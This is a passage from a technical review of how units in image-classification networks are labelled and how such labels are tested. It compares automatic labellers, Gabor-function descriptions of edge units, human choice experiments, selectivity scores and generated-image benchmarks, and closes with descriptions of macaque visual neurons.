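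| Interpretable units only, final label | 3.77 | 3.94 | 4.28 | 3.78 |

The crowd rated CLIP-Dissect's labels lowest for block 3, yet block 3 has the highest score for final labels in both tests. Its lead over block 4 in the first test is too small to mean much, but block 1 is clearly behind. These results don't fit the view that middle layers are the hard ones to label, at least in ResNet-50.

The crops may be part of the reason, because they show raters the detail that matters. Phrases also help with mixed units, because they can join two things with "and". An extended version of the system gives several labels to one unit, such as polka dots and metal textures for a unit in block 2. Raters may also be accepting vague phrases. For a mixed unit, the system tends to use a phrase like "patterned items", and a rater who sees ten patterned items has little reason to object.

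The low score in block 1 may reflect the system's limits more than the units themselves. The system turns images into captions before it compares them, so it loses anything the captions leave out. According to the paper, it will probably miss purely visual properties such as contrast and spatial arrangement. The system also gives GPT-3.5 two sample answers, "multicolored textiles" and "red-themed scenes", and many of the labels for early units follow that pattern, for example "blue-themed designs". Choosing between five candidate labels improved the ratings in every block except the first, perhaps because the candidates there were nearly the same.

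Three labelling methods have produced three different rankings of how easy the layers are to label. Network Dissection did worst in the first layer, CLIP-Dissect did best there and worst in or near block 3, and Describe-and-Dissect did worst in block 1 and well in block 3. The methods weren't all tested on the same network, but CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect produced different rankings for the same ResNet-50. The ranking seems to depend heavily on which kinds of features a method can express, so a low score for a layer isn't good evidence that its units are hard to describe.

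### Labellers that run experiments

LINE, a system that Zaigrajew and colleagues published in 2026, makes more use of generated images. It starts with the scores of ten ImageNet class names, five whose pictures activate the unit most and five chosen at random. Given these scores, a language model proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the label. On average, the language model had proposed the final label for a quarter of the units, and the rest kept one of the original class names.

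The main tests cover only late layers, which Zaigrajew and colleagues consider the most important for checking a model's safety. They score a label by its AUC, the chance that a generated picture of the label activates the unit more than an unrelated image does. LINE averages 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. In an additional test on lower layers, only LINE averaged above 0.8 in every layer.

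Early layers are easy to label by this measure, but wrong labels for low-level units can also get a high AUC. A unit that responds to red will be more active for pictures of fire engines than for random images, so "fire engine" would get an AUC close to 1. LINE starts from object names, and its image prompts use the wording "a realistic photo of a", which suits a fire engine better than redness or a direction of lines. A summary such as "curved shape" can score poorly because the generated images depict it badly. In one late ResNet-50 unit, the activation was about 2.6 for both "french horn" and "safety pin", but only 0.28 for "curved shape", which may well be what they have in common.

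Describe-and-Dissect's poor results conflict with its high ratings from people, who scored it well above CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame cropping, which they think produces misleading fragments and pushes the system towards broad labels. They doubt that cropping is useful even in lower layers. Raters may have accepted labels that were too broad for a generator to produce images that activated the unit.

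In MAIA, an earlier system from 2024, a language model that can read images plans its own experiments on a unit, using tools to select, generate and edit pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider such agents needlessly complex, but they don't include MAIA in their comparison. An agent that could recolour a zebra or paint stripes on a horse could test whether a unit responds to stripes or to zebras, which ranking existing photographs can't do.

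### Depth and feature type

All of these comparisons use depth as a proxy for feature type, as if early layers detected colours and textures and late layers detected objects. This is only roughly true even in AlexNet, where most of the rated texture units were in the last three layers. It may not hold at all in some newer networks.

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) measured how far four large networks organise images by low-level features at different depths. They computed the edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness of 2,000 images. For each property, they formed three groups of 100 images, with the highest, middle and lowest values. They then found each image's ten nearest neighbours according to a layer's activations and counted how many belonged to one of the same groups. If the layer's activations were unrelated to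 these properties, the share would be about 15 per cent.

The share was more than 48 per cent in an early layer of all four networks. By the late layers it had fallen considerably in ViT and ConvNeXt, which were trained to classify images. It stayed high in DINOv2, which learned without labels, and in iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel and where the share rose to 51 per cent in the middle layer before declining slightly. The training task is the more likely reason for the split, because a classifier can discard the colour of the lawn once it has recognised the dog. Architecture doesn't explain it, since ViT, DINOv2 and iGPT are all transformers, but the networks also differ in size and training data.

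Mahaut and Baroni studied whole layers, and a layer can keep information about colour without having a single unit that responds only to colour. Their result therefore doesn't show that DINOv2 has texture units near its output, but it does make depth an unreliable stand-in for feature type in networks trained without labels. Using depth this way is more reasonable for classifiers, such as the ResNets that Oikarinen and Weng tested, but even there a low score for block 3 could come from its textures, its object parts or its mixed units. Separating these would require sorting the ratings by what each unit responds to, as Zhou and colleagues did for AlexNet.

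## The view that formulas and pictures describe low-level units better than words

On this view, researchers understand low-level units well, and people struggle to label them only because words describe them poorly. The units respond to properties that vary continuously, such as angle and spacing, for which everyday English has only a few coarse terms. The label "horizontal lines", for example, doesn't specify how far apart the lines are or how far they can tilt before the unit stops responding. A formula can specify both, and pictures can show angle and spacing to someone who doesn't read formulas.

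The view depends on low-level units having simple formulas, not just exact ones, because every unit in a network has an exact formula. The weights specify a dog unit near the output as exactly as an edge unit near the input, but the dog unit's formula contains millions of numbers. A few numbers nearly capture the edge unit, and each corresponds to a visible property. The view is strongest for edges and curves and has less support for textures.

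### An edge unit in words and in numbers

Many edge units in the first layer resemble a Gabor function, a pattern of stripes that fades away from its centre. *Learning Through Time in the Thalamocortical Loops* (2014), which uses the function to model cells in the visual cortex, multiplies a sine wave running in one direction by a bell-shaped weighting. If x and y are distances from the centre of the filter, a common form is

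g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ),

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

| Parameter | What it sets | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ, wavelength | distance from one light stripe to the next | 6 pixels |
| θ, orientation | direction in which the stripes repeat | 0°, so the stripes are vertical |
| ψ, phase | where light and dark fall around the centre | −90°, so dark is on the left and light on the right |
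| σ, envelope width | how quickly the pattern fades | 2.4 pixels |
| γ, aspect ratio | whether the pattern is round or elongated | 1, so it is round |

The envelope width σ is 40 per cent of the wavelength, following *Object recognition in primates* (2024), which uses this value because it is typical of edge-sensitive cells in monkeys and cats.

Most people would say this unit responds to vertical edges or stripes. To see what those words leave out, suppose the filter is 11 pixels wide, as in AlexNet's first layer. The unit multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, adds the products and sets negative totals to zero. For each pattern, the table gives the unit's strongest response at any position, as a share of its response to the preferred edge or stripes.

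| Pattern | Do the words fit? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, dark on the left | yes | 100% |
| Vertical edge, dark on the right | yes | 29% |
| Vertical stripes, 6 pixels apart | yes | 100% |
| Vertical stripes, 12 pixels apart | yes | 46% |
| Vertical stripes, 3 pixels apart | yes | 4% |
| Stripes 6 pixels apart, tilted by 30° | doubtful | 46% |
| Stripes 6 pixels apart, tilted by 45° | no | 16% |

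The label "vertical stripes" fits the 3-pixel stripes, which the unit barely responds to. It arguably excludes the stripes tilted by 30 degrees, although the unit responds to them as strongly as to vertical stripes at twice the preferred spacing. A longer phrase would be better, such as "near-vertical edges, dark on the left, or stripes about six pixels apart", but its precision comes from the numbers.

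The parameters can also distinguish units that share a label, such as the five that MIT CSAIL lists as "veined" in AlexNet's first layer. *Object recognition in primates* specifies 7,088 filters with just four wavelengths, 16 filter shapes per wavelength, one envelope ratio and a rule for spacing the filters across the image.

### How closely real units follow the formula

Learned filters only approximate Gabor functions. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fitted Gabor functions to the filters in one network's first layer and kept the 48 filters that matched best. The average correlation between those filters and their fitted functions was 0.93, so the formula accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation in their weights. Some of the other filters had more complex shapes.

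The part of a filter that the formula misses may not matter much to the network. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) forced the early filters of several networks to be Gabor functions and then trained the networks as usual. These networks classified images about as accurately as the standard versions, and sometimes more accurately. A standard network may still use the irregularities in its own filters.

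Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tried to recover the parameters from activations alone. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. They used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in data, to extract 16 directions, and generated images to show what changed along each one. In each of the first two layers, they found directions for the frequency, angle and phase of edges, and for four colour contrasts, such as orange against blue.

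The formula view predicts these properties. But Dey and colleagues judged the images by eye while looking for seven properties they had listed in advance, and they warn of confirmation bias. Their test on an artificial set of 28 Gabor filters was more rigorous because they knew the right answer. The same method found all three parameters, whereas principal component analysis, a more common technique, missed the angle.

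### Sorting units into families by hand

Dey and colleagues took their list from a 2020 survey by Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI, who sorted the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families. The units in each family detect the same kind of thing at different angles, sizes or colours.

| Layer | Units | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | Gabor filters (28 units), colour contrast |
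| Second | 64 | Gabor filters, complex Gabor filters, low frequency, colour contrast, hatching |
| Third | 192 | lines (about a quarter of the units), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| Fourth | 256 | high-low frequency (15 units), curves, small circles, triangles |
| Fifth | 480 | curves (10 units), object boundaries, parting fur, small heads |

Gabor filters make up 44 per cent of the first layer. Gabor filters and colour contrast units together make up 85 per cent, according to *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item about the survey. About ten units belong to neither family. The number of families grows with depth, to more than a dozen in the fifth layer. Olah's team found many units there that no longer had a simple low-level description but were not yet specific to an object. Some seemed to be early steps towards detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other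 things.

The families show that a few technical terms can cover most of the first layer. "Complex Gabor", for example, means a unit that responds to edges at one angle, regardless of which side is dark or exactly where the edge lies. But one team sorted the units by its own judgement and spent only a few minutes on some of them, so the sorting doesn't show whether other people would group them the same way. As Dynamically Typed notes, Olah's team allowed that the families might be useful to people but somewhat arbitrary.

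The units that don't fit a family may still be possible to describe. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, a method for finding meaningful combinations of units, to the same five layers. This revealed curve features that researchers had missed by looking at one unit at a time, and it identified a role for some units that had seemed uninterpretable. The results suggest that early layers also contain mixed units, which neither a word nor a short formula would describe well.

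### Curve units

*Curve Detectors* tests a short description more thoroughly than any of the label ratings. It measures tuning curves for ten curve units in InceptionV1's fifth layer. A tuning curve shows how a unit's activation changes as one property of the image changes. The tuning curves for angle are bell-shaped, and as one unit stops responding to a rotating curve, another starts. Together the ten units respond to most angles, and units that respond to curves at two different angles help fill the gaps.

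The researchers also drew their own curves, varying the angle and the curvature. Simple drawings raised activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. The drawings help because a unit's top images can suggest the wrong word. Many of the strongest images for the unit they studied most closely show clocks, so someone labelling it might well write "clocks", although a drawing of a bare curve activates it strongly.

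Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's activations. Images that he judged to contain a suitable curve, even an imperfect one, accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total activation across the dataset. The researchers attribute most of the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and they found faint curves in many images that he had classed as unrelated. They may be right, but they looked for these curves afterwards, using a method designed to show what activated the unit. The figure could also mean that "curve at this angle" describes the unit's strong responses well but its many weak ones less well.

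Tuning curves also miss some of a unit's behavior. Barely visible changes in the angle or curvature of the drawn curves sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, and a smooth formula with two parameters doesn't predict such jumps.

In the sequel, *Curve Circuits*, the same researchers built a small network by hand that imitates the curve units. Building a unit requires knowing how it works, and a label doesn't provide that knowledge.

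### A feature with several names

The high-low frequency units, which respond where fine detail gives way to coarse detail, had no common name when researchers surveying InceptionV1's fourth layer found 15 of them. The top images for one of these units include the lattice of a microphone, the feathers on a hummingbird's head and the text of a watermark. A person labeling them could easily write "objects on a blurred background", which is close but wrong where there is no object boundary.

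The researchers then drew patterns, varying the angle of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and the 15 together covered the full circle. The weights show that each unit combines two groups of units from the previous layer, one for high frequencies and one for low, and arranges them on opposite sides. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, in each case about 30 per cent of the way through the network.

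Entezari and Bair (2019) had already described a set of AlexNet units that respond to "spatial boundaries defined by blur contrast". This sounds like the same feature, since blur removes fine detail and both teams found their units in early to middle layers. If the two teams did find the same units, both understood what the units responded to and described them accurately, but chose names with no main word in common.

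### Texture units and what they ignore

A Gabor function specifies where light and dark must fall, but a texture unit may respond the same way wherever they fall. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) generated many different images that strongly activate the same unit in VGG-19, another image classifier. The unit's response depends on what the images share, not on what varies among them. One unit responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. The size of the grid and the colour of its lines affect the response, but the position and angle of the lines and the background colour do not.

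The paper calls such units texture detectors and contrasts them with shape detectors, for which the position of the parts matters. One shape detector responds to a circle in the lower half of its receptive field. Most units fall between these extremes.

A good description of these units lists what they ignore as well as what they respond to. Top images are a poor guide to what a unit ignores. If the 15 strongest patches all happen to show horizontal grids, a viewer can't tell whether the angle matters. A set of generated images is more informative because the images are deliberately varied. But once someone has worked out what the grid unit ignores, an ordinary sentence can describe it adequately, apart from the exact scale, so finding out what the unit does is harder than putting it into words.

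### Choosing images instead of naming them

If early units are hard to label because words describe them poorly, people should do as well on early units as on late ones in a test that requires no words. Borowski and colleagues introduced such a test in 2021, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used it on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023).

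1. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit most and nine that activate it least.
2. Two new photographs appear, one that activates the unit strongly and one that doesn't.
3. The participant picks the photograph that should activate the unit more and rates their confidence.

The unit's score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 84 randomly chosen units from each network, and 30 people saw each unit. With real photographs as reference images, each of the nine networks averaged about 80 per cent. The researchers also tried synthetic images generated to maximise or minimise a unit's activation, except for the two vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to make such images for them. Participants did worse with synthetic images than with photographs in every network where both were tested. Borowski's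 team had found the same for GoogLeNet alone. So people can learn something about what a unit responds to from pictures, but they learn less from synthetic images, even though these should be purer examples.

In seven of the nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found no substantial correlation between a layer's depth and its average score. The other two, a ResNet and a vision transformer trained like CLIP on 400 million captioned images, had clearly higher scores in later layers. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed much weaker correlations, so the difference probably comes from the training.

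In most of these networks, early units did not do worse when people didn't have to name anything. This supports the view that naming causes at least part of the difficulty in early layers, but there are several reasons for caution.

The experiment's most important limitation is that it left out the first convolutional layers, on the grounds that researchers can interpret those filters directly. In GoogLeNet it skipped the first three layers, which contain most of the Gabor filters. The weakest human labels for textures in AlexNet came from the first layer, so the experiment has no data where the comparison matters most. It also sorts units by depth rather than by what they respond to. The lack of a correlation with depth could hide a difference between textures and objects if each kind is spread over many layers.

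The correlation also detects only a steady rise or fall. It could be close to zero even if scores dipped in the middle layers and recovered, as CLIP-Dissect's ratings did for ResNet-18. There is little data on individual layers. ResNet-50 has about 50 convolutional layers and as many normalisation layers, so 84 units drawn evenly across them leave many layers with one unit or none. With 30 answers per unit, a score near 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

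The images that activate a unit least may also help more in early layers. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) reports that in InceptionV1, the most exciting and most inhibiting images look related for an early unit but arbitrarily paired for a later one. For a curve unit, the most inhibiting images contain curves that face another way, so a viewer can see that direction matters. People who wrote or rated labels for AlexNet had no such images for comparison. Good scores in early layers could therefore reflect better evidence about the unit as well as not having to name it.

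### Harder choices

The 80 per cent figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs are among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two ResNets with the same reference images but less extreme new photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Scores fell sharply even with this small change, and with synthetic reference images they fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

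One possible reason is that the units behave differently at lower activations, as mixed units would. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations taper off smoothly from a single peak, with no separate cluster at the top, and conclude that the new photographs reflect the same kind of behaviour. But a mixed unit could also produce a smooth distribution, since its responses to dogs and to cars could overlap completely.

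Another possible reason is that extreme examples, unlike a tuning curve, don't show how activation falls off. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against using only top images than against pictures in general. A display covering the whole range of activations might do much better.

None of these experiments compares pictures with words directly. Researchers could do so by giving one group of participants a unit's reference images and another group only its label, then having both groups choose between the same photographs. If the formula view is right, the label group should do worse relative to the image group on edge and texture units than on object units.

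### Searching and auditing

People usually want labels because they can't study every unit. Someone checking whether a network relies on watermarks to classify images wants to type "watermark" and get a list of units, which a page of pictures for each unit doesn't allow. An auditor with several thousand sets of pictures also has to look through them all and decide what the pictures in each set have in common, and labels are meant to make that unnecessary.

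Testing each unit with people would also be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running their experiment on GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They therefore released their data so that others could develop automatic measures. Studying single units in detail takes even longer. The *Curve Detectors* researchers expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it, although they say they grasped the basics at first glance.

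The objection is that a formula or picture may be accurate but not the kind of description most labelling needs. This is a stronger objection to pictures than to formulas, because a computer can search numbers more easily than words. For example, if each edge unit has an angle recorded, a computer can easily find every unit within ten degrees of vertical, which it could not do using English labels.

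Defenders of words can reply that names can be taught. "High-low frequency detector" takes one sentence to explain and then works like any other label, and radiologists already use a vocabulary for patterns that most people couldn't name. Teaching a vocabulary would solve the problem of missing words, but no one has tested whether it would also make people agree on labels for these families. When each team coins its own names, one feature can end up with two, as may have happened with a blur feature. Someone would have to settle on a list and train people to use it, which hardly seems worthwhile for a single round of crowd ratings but might be for a profession that audits networks.

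A label could also combine a family name with a few parameters, as in "edge, vertical, dark on the left, 6 pixels". The name makes the unit easy to find, and the parameters distinguish it from others in the same family. A program could measure these parameters by showing every unit the same drawn edges, stripes and curves, which would take very little effort compared with human testing. But it could measure only the properties that someone had thought to vary. Researchers had not expected the high-low frequency units to exist, and found them by looking through a layer unit by unit.

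## Whether agreement shows that a label is right

In the AlexNet ratings, people accepted 65 per cent of the automatic labels for object units and 48 per cent of those for texture units. This gap doesn't show that the object labels are more accurate, because a label can fit a unit's top images and still be wrong about most of what the unit does. When researchers checked object labels against a wider range of images, they found that many of the labels were poor. In a test on brain neurons, descriptions of low-level features worked about as well as descriptions of complex ones, at least for describing what activates a neuron.

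Raters who vote on a label see only the images that activate the unit most, so their agreement doesn't test whether the label predicts the unit's responses to other images. They could agree on "butterfly" without seeing any butterflies that leave the unit inactive.

This problem may affect object labels more than colour labels, since Oikarinen and Weng found that colour units stay consistent further down their ranking of images than units for higher-level concepts do.

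### Butterfly units in AlexNet

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of how selective a unit is for one class. They examined about 5,200 units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 721,536 images that the network had classified correctly. The units came from the fifth convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it, where each unit gives a single number based on the whole image.

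| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-image share | share of the 60 strongest images that belong to the class | above 90% for 14 units in the second fully connected layer |
| Mean difference | (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the mean activation for the class and μ₂ for all other images | above 0.9 for 1,487 units in the same layer |
| Error-free hits | share of the class that activates the unit more than any image from another class does | 8% at best |
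| Informedness | share of the class above a threshold minus the share of other images above it, at the best threshold | 0.91 at best |

(Gale and colleagues call the top-image share "precision", whereas Oikarinen and colleagues call the same quantity "recall".)

AlexNet appears to have many object detectors by the first two measures but none by the third. The mean difference is especially misleading. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although orangutans were the most common class among images near the top of its range, at 14 per cent.

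Raters can agree on a label that doesn't describe what a unit detects, as one unit in the first fully connected layer shows. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so nearly any rater would accept the label "Monarch butterfly". But those 59 are only 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and another 72 don't activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If that feature is a pattern of orange and black, a texture or colour label would be more accurate than "Monarch butterfly", even though fewer people might agree on it.

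The unit with the highest informedness also responds to Monarch butterflies. Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the images above its best threshold show something else. That figure must be slightly too high, since an informedness of 0.91 allows at most about 98 per cent. The proportion is high mostly because Monarchs are rare in the dataset. An informedness of 0.91 means that the unit exceeds its threshold for at least 91 per cent of the Monarchs and at most 9 per cent of the other images. Nine per cent of 720,000 images is about 65,000, while only 1,241 images show Monarchs. If half the images showed Monarchs, at most about 8 per cent of those above the threshold would show something else.

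This also explains why Bau and colleagues could call a unit a good airplane detector in 2020. The balanced accuracy they reported corresponds to an informedness of only 0.71, so the butterfly unit is better by that measure. The two groups mainly disagree about what a detector should do when its object is rare. The stricter standard matters more to someone using labels to predict a network's behaviour on ordinary photographs, because most objects are rare.

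Scoring units against single ImageNet classes also penalizes units that respond to broader categories. A unit that responded to all dogs would get a low top-image share, because ImageNet divides dogs into 118 breeds.

This objection doesn't apply to buses, for which Gale and colleagues combined three classes. They took one layer from each of three deeper networks and tested all 49 units there that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" on 100,000 photographs, 300 of which came from the bus classes. No unit had more than 58 photographs from those classes among the 100 that activated it most strongly. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses (0.11) had none. Some photographs from other classes may have shown a bus in the background, which would count unfairly against the units, and 58 is far more than the 0.3 expected by chance. But many of these labels would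 fail even a vote on top images.

### When people agree on the wrong object

Gale and colleagues also tested whether the name people agree on for a unit matches what activates it. For each unit, they generated 100 images that strongly activate it and showed them together to five or six people. The participants said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. The table covers the fifth convolutional layer, the first fully connected layer and the output layer.

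| | Fifth convolutional | Fully connected | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Agreement on the name, for those units | 89.5% | 80.4% | 96.5% |
| Name matches the class of the strongest photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |

Participants had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the low figures in the first two rows don't mean that hidden units are impossible to describe.

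The last two rows are more relevant. In the fifth convolutional layer, people who saw an object usually agreed on its name, but the name matched the photograph that activated the unit most strongly only about a third of the time. Checking against one photograph is crude, and the figure comes from about 11 units. But the same check succeeded for 95 per cent of the output units, so it works where the right label is known. In the hidden layers, then, agreement about what a set of pictures showed was poor evidence of which photographs activated the unit.

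### What an IoU of 0.04 means

Network Dissection's threshold has drawn a similar objection, though the method doesn't rely on votes. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, criticises Bau and colleagues for setting the cut-off at 0.04 without explaining why, and notes that even their best examples have an IoU of only about 0.3. He adds that up to 37 units in a ResNet match "airplane", and that only about a quarter of the listed concepts match any unit.

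An IoU of 0.04 is worse for a small concept than for a large one. If the concept and the unit's active region cover equal areas, only 8 per cent of the active region lies on the concept, and calling the unit a detector is hard to defend. If the concept covers ten times as much area as the active region, 42 per cent does. For very common colours, even a perfect detector can't reach 0.04. Freiesleben is therefore right that the cut-off is too low for many objects, but a higher one would exclude even more good colour units.

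Freiesleben also objects that a unit represents a concept only if removing the unit impairs the network's handling of that concept. In a follow-up study by Zhou and colleagues, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. The small average is weak evidence against the labels, since the remaining airplane units may compensate for a missing one. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 airplane units would also do little damage, but he cites no test of this. In any case, his objection concerns how the network uses a unit, and a label can be right about what activates a unit even if the network hardly uses it.

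### Scores that don't notice a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 common scores. They took units with a known or best-fitting concept, deliberately damaged the concept's labels, and checked whether each score fell.

The missing labels test removed half of the concept's labels at random, to imitate a label that is too specific. The extra labels test added false labels at random until the concept was twice as common, to imitate a label that is too general. A score passed if it fell by at least a small margin for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests. For some of the scores, the table gives the share of units for which the score fell, averaged over several vision and language models.

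| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Share of concept images that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| AUC, as used to compare LINE with other systems | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |

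Votes on top images measure the score in the first row, which never falls when the label becomes too general. Suppose a unit is active for exactly the 10 images out of 10,000 that show a concept. If a broader label also covers 10 other images, none of those activate the unit, so the share of top images that fit the label stays at 100 per cent.

AUC has the opposite problem. If five of the ten true labels disappear, the five images that are still labelled activate the unit more than nearly all the others, so the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975. IoU falls to 0.5 in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most failures occur with rare concepts like this one. For concepts present in more than 10 per cent of images, the share of top images was the only measure that still failed the extra labels test.

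Another test measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, mostly for output units and other units with known concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and the share of top images 0.67. So voting on top images is informative, but it is one of the weaker ways to choose a label.

A score that passes both tests can still be unreliable in some settings. Network Dissection always counts about 0.5 per cent of pixels as active, so if a colour covers 20 per cent of pixels, removing half its labels lowers a perfect detector's IoU only from 0.0250 to 0.0244. Oikarinen and colleagues require a drop of 0.001, so IoU would fail their test for this detector.

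Given these results, some of the gap between object and texture labels in the AlexNet votes could come from how general the labels were. A broad label such as "animal" loses no votes when raters see only top images, but a narrow one such as "chequered" loses a vote if half the images show a different pattern. Objects have many broad names. The published ratings can't be used to check this explanation.

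### Drawing pictures from a label

If a label is right, new pictures of what it names should activate the unit. Votes don't test this prediction, but it can be tested with pictures generated by a text-to-image model. *CoSy*, short for Concept Synthesis, does this in three steps.

1. An image generator draws a set of pictures from the label.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the benchmark records the unit's mean activation for each image.
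3. Two scores compare the results. One is the AUC, which Zaigrajew and colleagues also used when they tested LINE on this benchmark. The other is the difference between the two mean activations, divided by the standard deviation for the control photographs.

The benchmark works well where the right label is known. For 50 output units of a ResNet-18, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a mean difference of 6.5 standard deviations. Random class names scored 0.47 and −0.1.

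*CoSy* also tested four labelling systems on 50 random units from each of the four blocks of ResNet-18 and from its output layer. All four scored higher closer to the output, more clearly in the mean difference than in the AUC. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which builds labels from the names of image classes, did fairly well throughout. MILAN and FALCON, which describes units with the help of CLIP, had an AUC of around 0.5, no better than guessing. The paper concludes that labels are less accurate in lower layers.

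The scores may also be lower because image generators draw abstract labels badly. MILAN often wrote labels such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", and *CoSy* acknowledges that a generator may struggle with "white objects". Anybody can understand that label, which weakens *CoSy*'s argument that such failures reflect badly on the label because labels should be understandable to people. *CoSy* checked its generated pictures against photographs of named objects and scenes, so we don't know how well they depict colours and textures.

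The control photographs also make common features look harder to label. Suppose a unit responds to a kind of edge that appears in 40 per cent of ordinary photographs, and its label describes that edge perfectly. The generated pictures activate the unit more strongly than the 60 per cent of photographs without the edge, but more strongly than only half of the others, which gives an AUC of 0.8. An equally good label for a rare object gets almost 1. Lower layers detect edges and colours, which are more common than any one object, so their labels should score lower even if they are equally good.

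Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests on generated pictures are also biased towards labels that are too specific, such as "fire engine" for a unit that responds to red. Votes on top images are biased towards labels that are too general, so a label that does well on both tests deserves more trust than one that has passed only one.

### Descriptions of neurons in the macaque brain

The most thorough test of low-level descriptions comes from neuroscience. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) described neurons in two areas of the macaque visual system. V1 is the first visual area of the cortex, and its neurons respond mainly to edges and stripes. V4 is a later area whose neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

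The responses to the test images were model predictions rather than recordings from live neurons. Researchers had recorded neurons in monkeys looking at photographs and trained networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. Lad and colleagues, who call these networks digital twins, kept only the neurons whose responses the twins predicted reasonably well, 438 in V1 and 205 in V4.

1. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through the twin and selected the 15 that activated the neuron most and the 15 that activated it least.
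2. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each image. From the captions alone, it then wrote a paragraph on what the strongest images had in common, including size, position and contrast, and what could vary without affecting the response. For neurons with enough background activity to suppress, it also described the weakest images.
3. Gemini turned each description into 15 prompts, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 drew a picture for each.
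4. The researchers rotated each picture through a full circle, shifted it slightly, and resized it by up to 10 per cent. They kept the version with the strongest predicted response, or the weakest when testing suppression.

The table shows how many neurons responded to at least one picture in the extreme range of their responses to photographs. That range is above the 95th or 99th percentile for activation and below the 5th or 1st for suppression. The random columns give the results for randomly chosen photographs that the researchers rotated, shifted and resized in the same way.

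| | Neurons | 95th or 5th | Random | 99th or 1st | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activation | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, activation | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, suppression | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, suppression | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

Descriptions of V1 neurons did as well on activation as descriptions of V4 neurons. If words described low-level features poorly, the V1 descriptions should have done worse.

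The rotation step weakens this result considerably. Lad and colleagues searched every angle because the image generator can't reliably draw an edge at the angle a neuron prefers, so a description that gave the wrong angle, or none, could still pass. Angle is one of the main things that distinguish V1 neurons, and is one of the parameters in the Gabor functions that model them. The test shows that words can capture the kind of pattern a V1 neuron responds to, but it doesn't show whether they can also capture the pattern's orientation.

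The comparison with random photographs may also be uneven, because a neuron counts as a success if the best of its 15 generated pictures reaches the threshold. With 15 random photographs per neuron, the chance that at least one would exceed the 95th percentile is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 per cent, even without rotation. The reported rate for random photographs is only 8 or 9 per cent, so the baseline probably doesn't use the best of 15. Extra attempts are unlikely to explain the results at the 99th percentile, where 15 random photographs would succeed only 14 per cent of the time.

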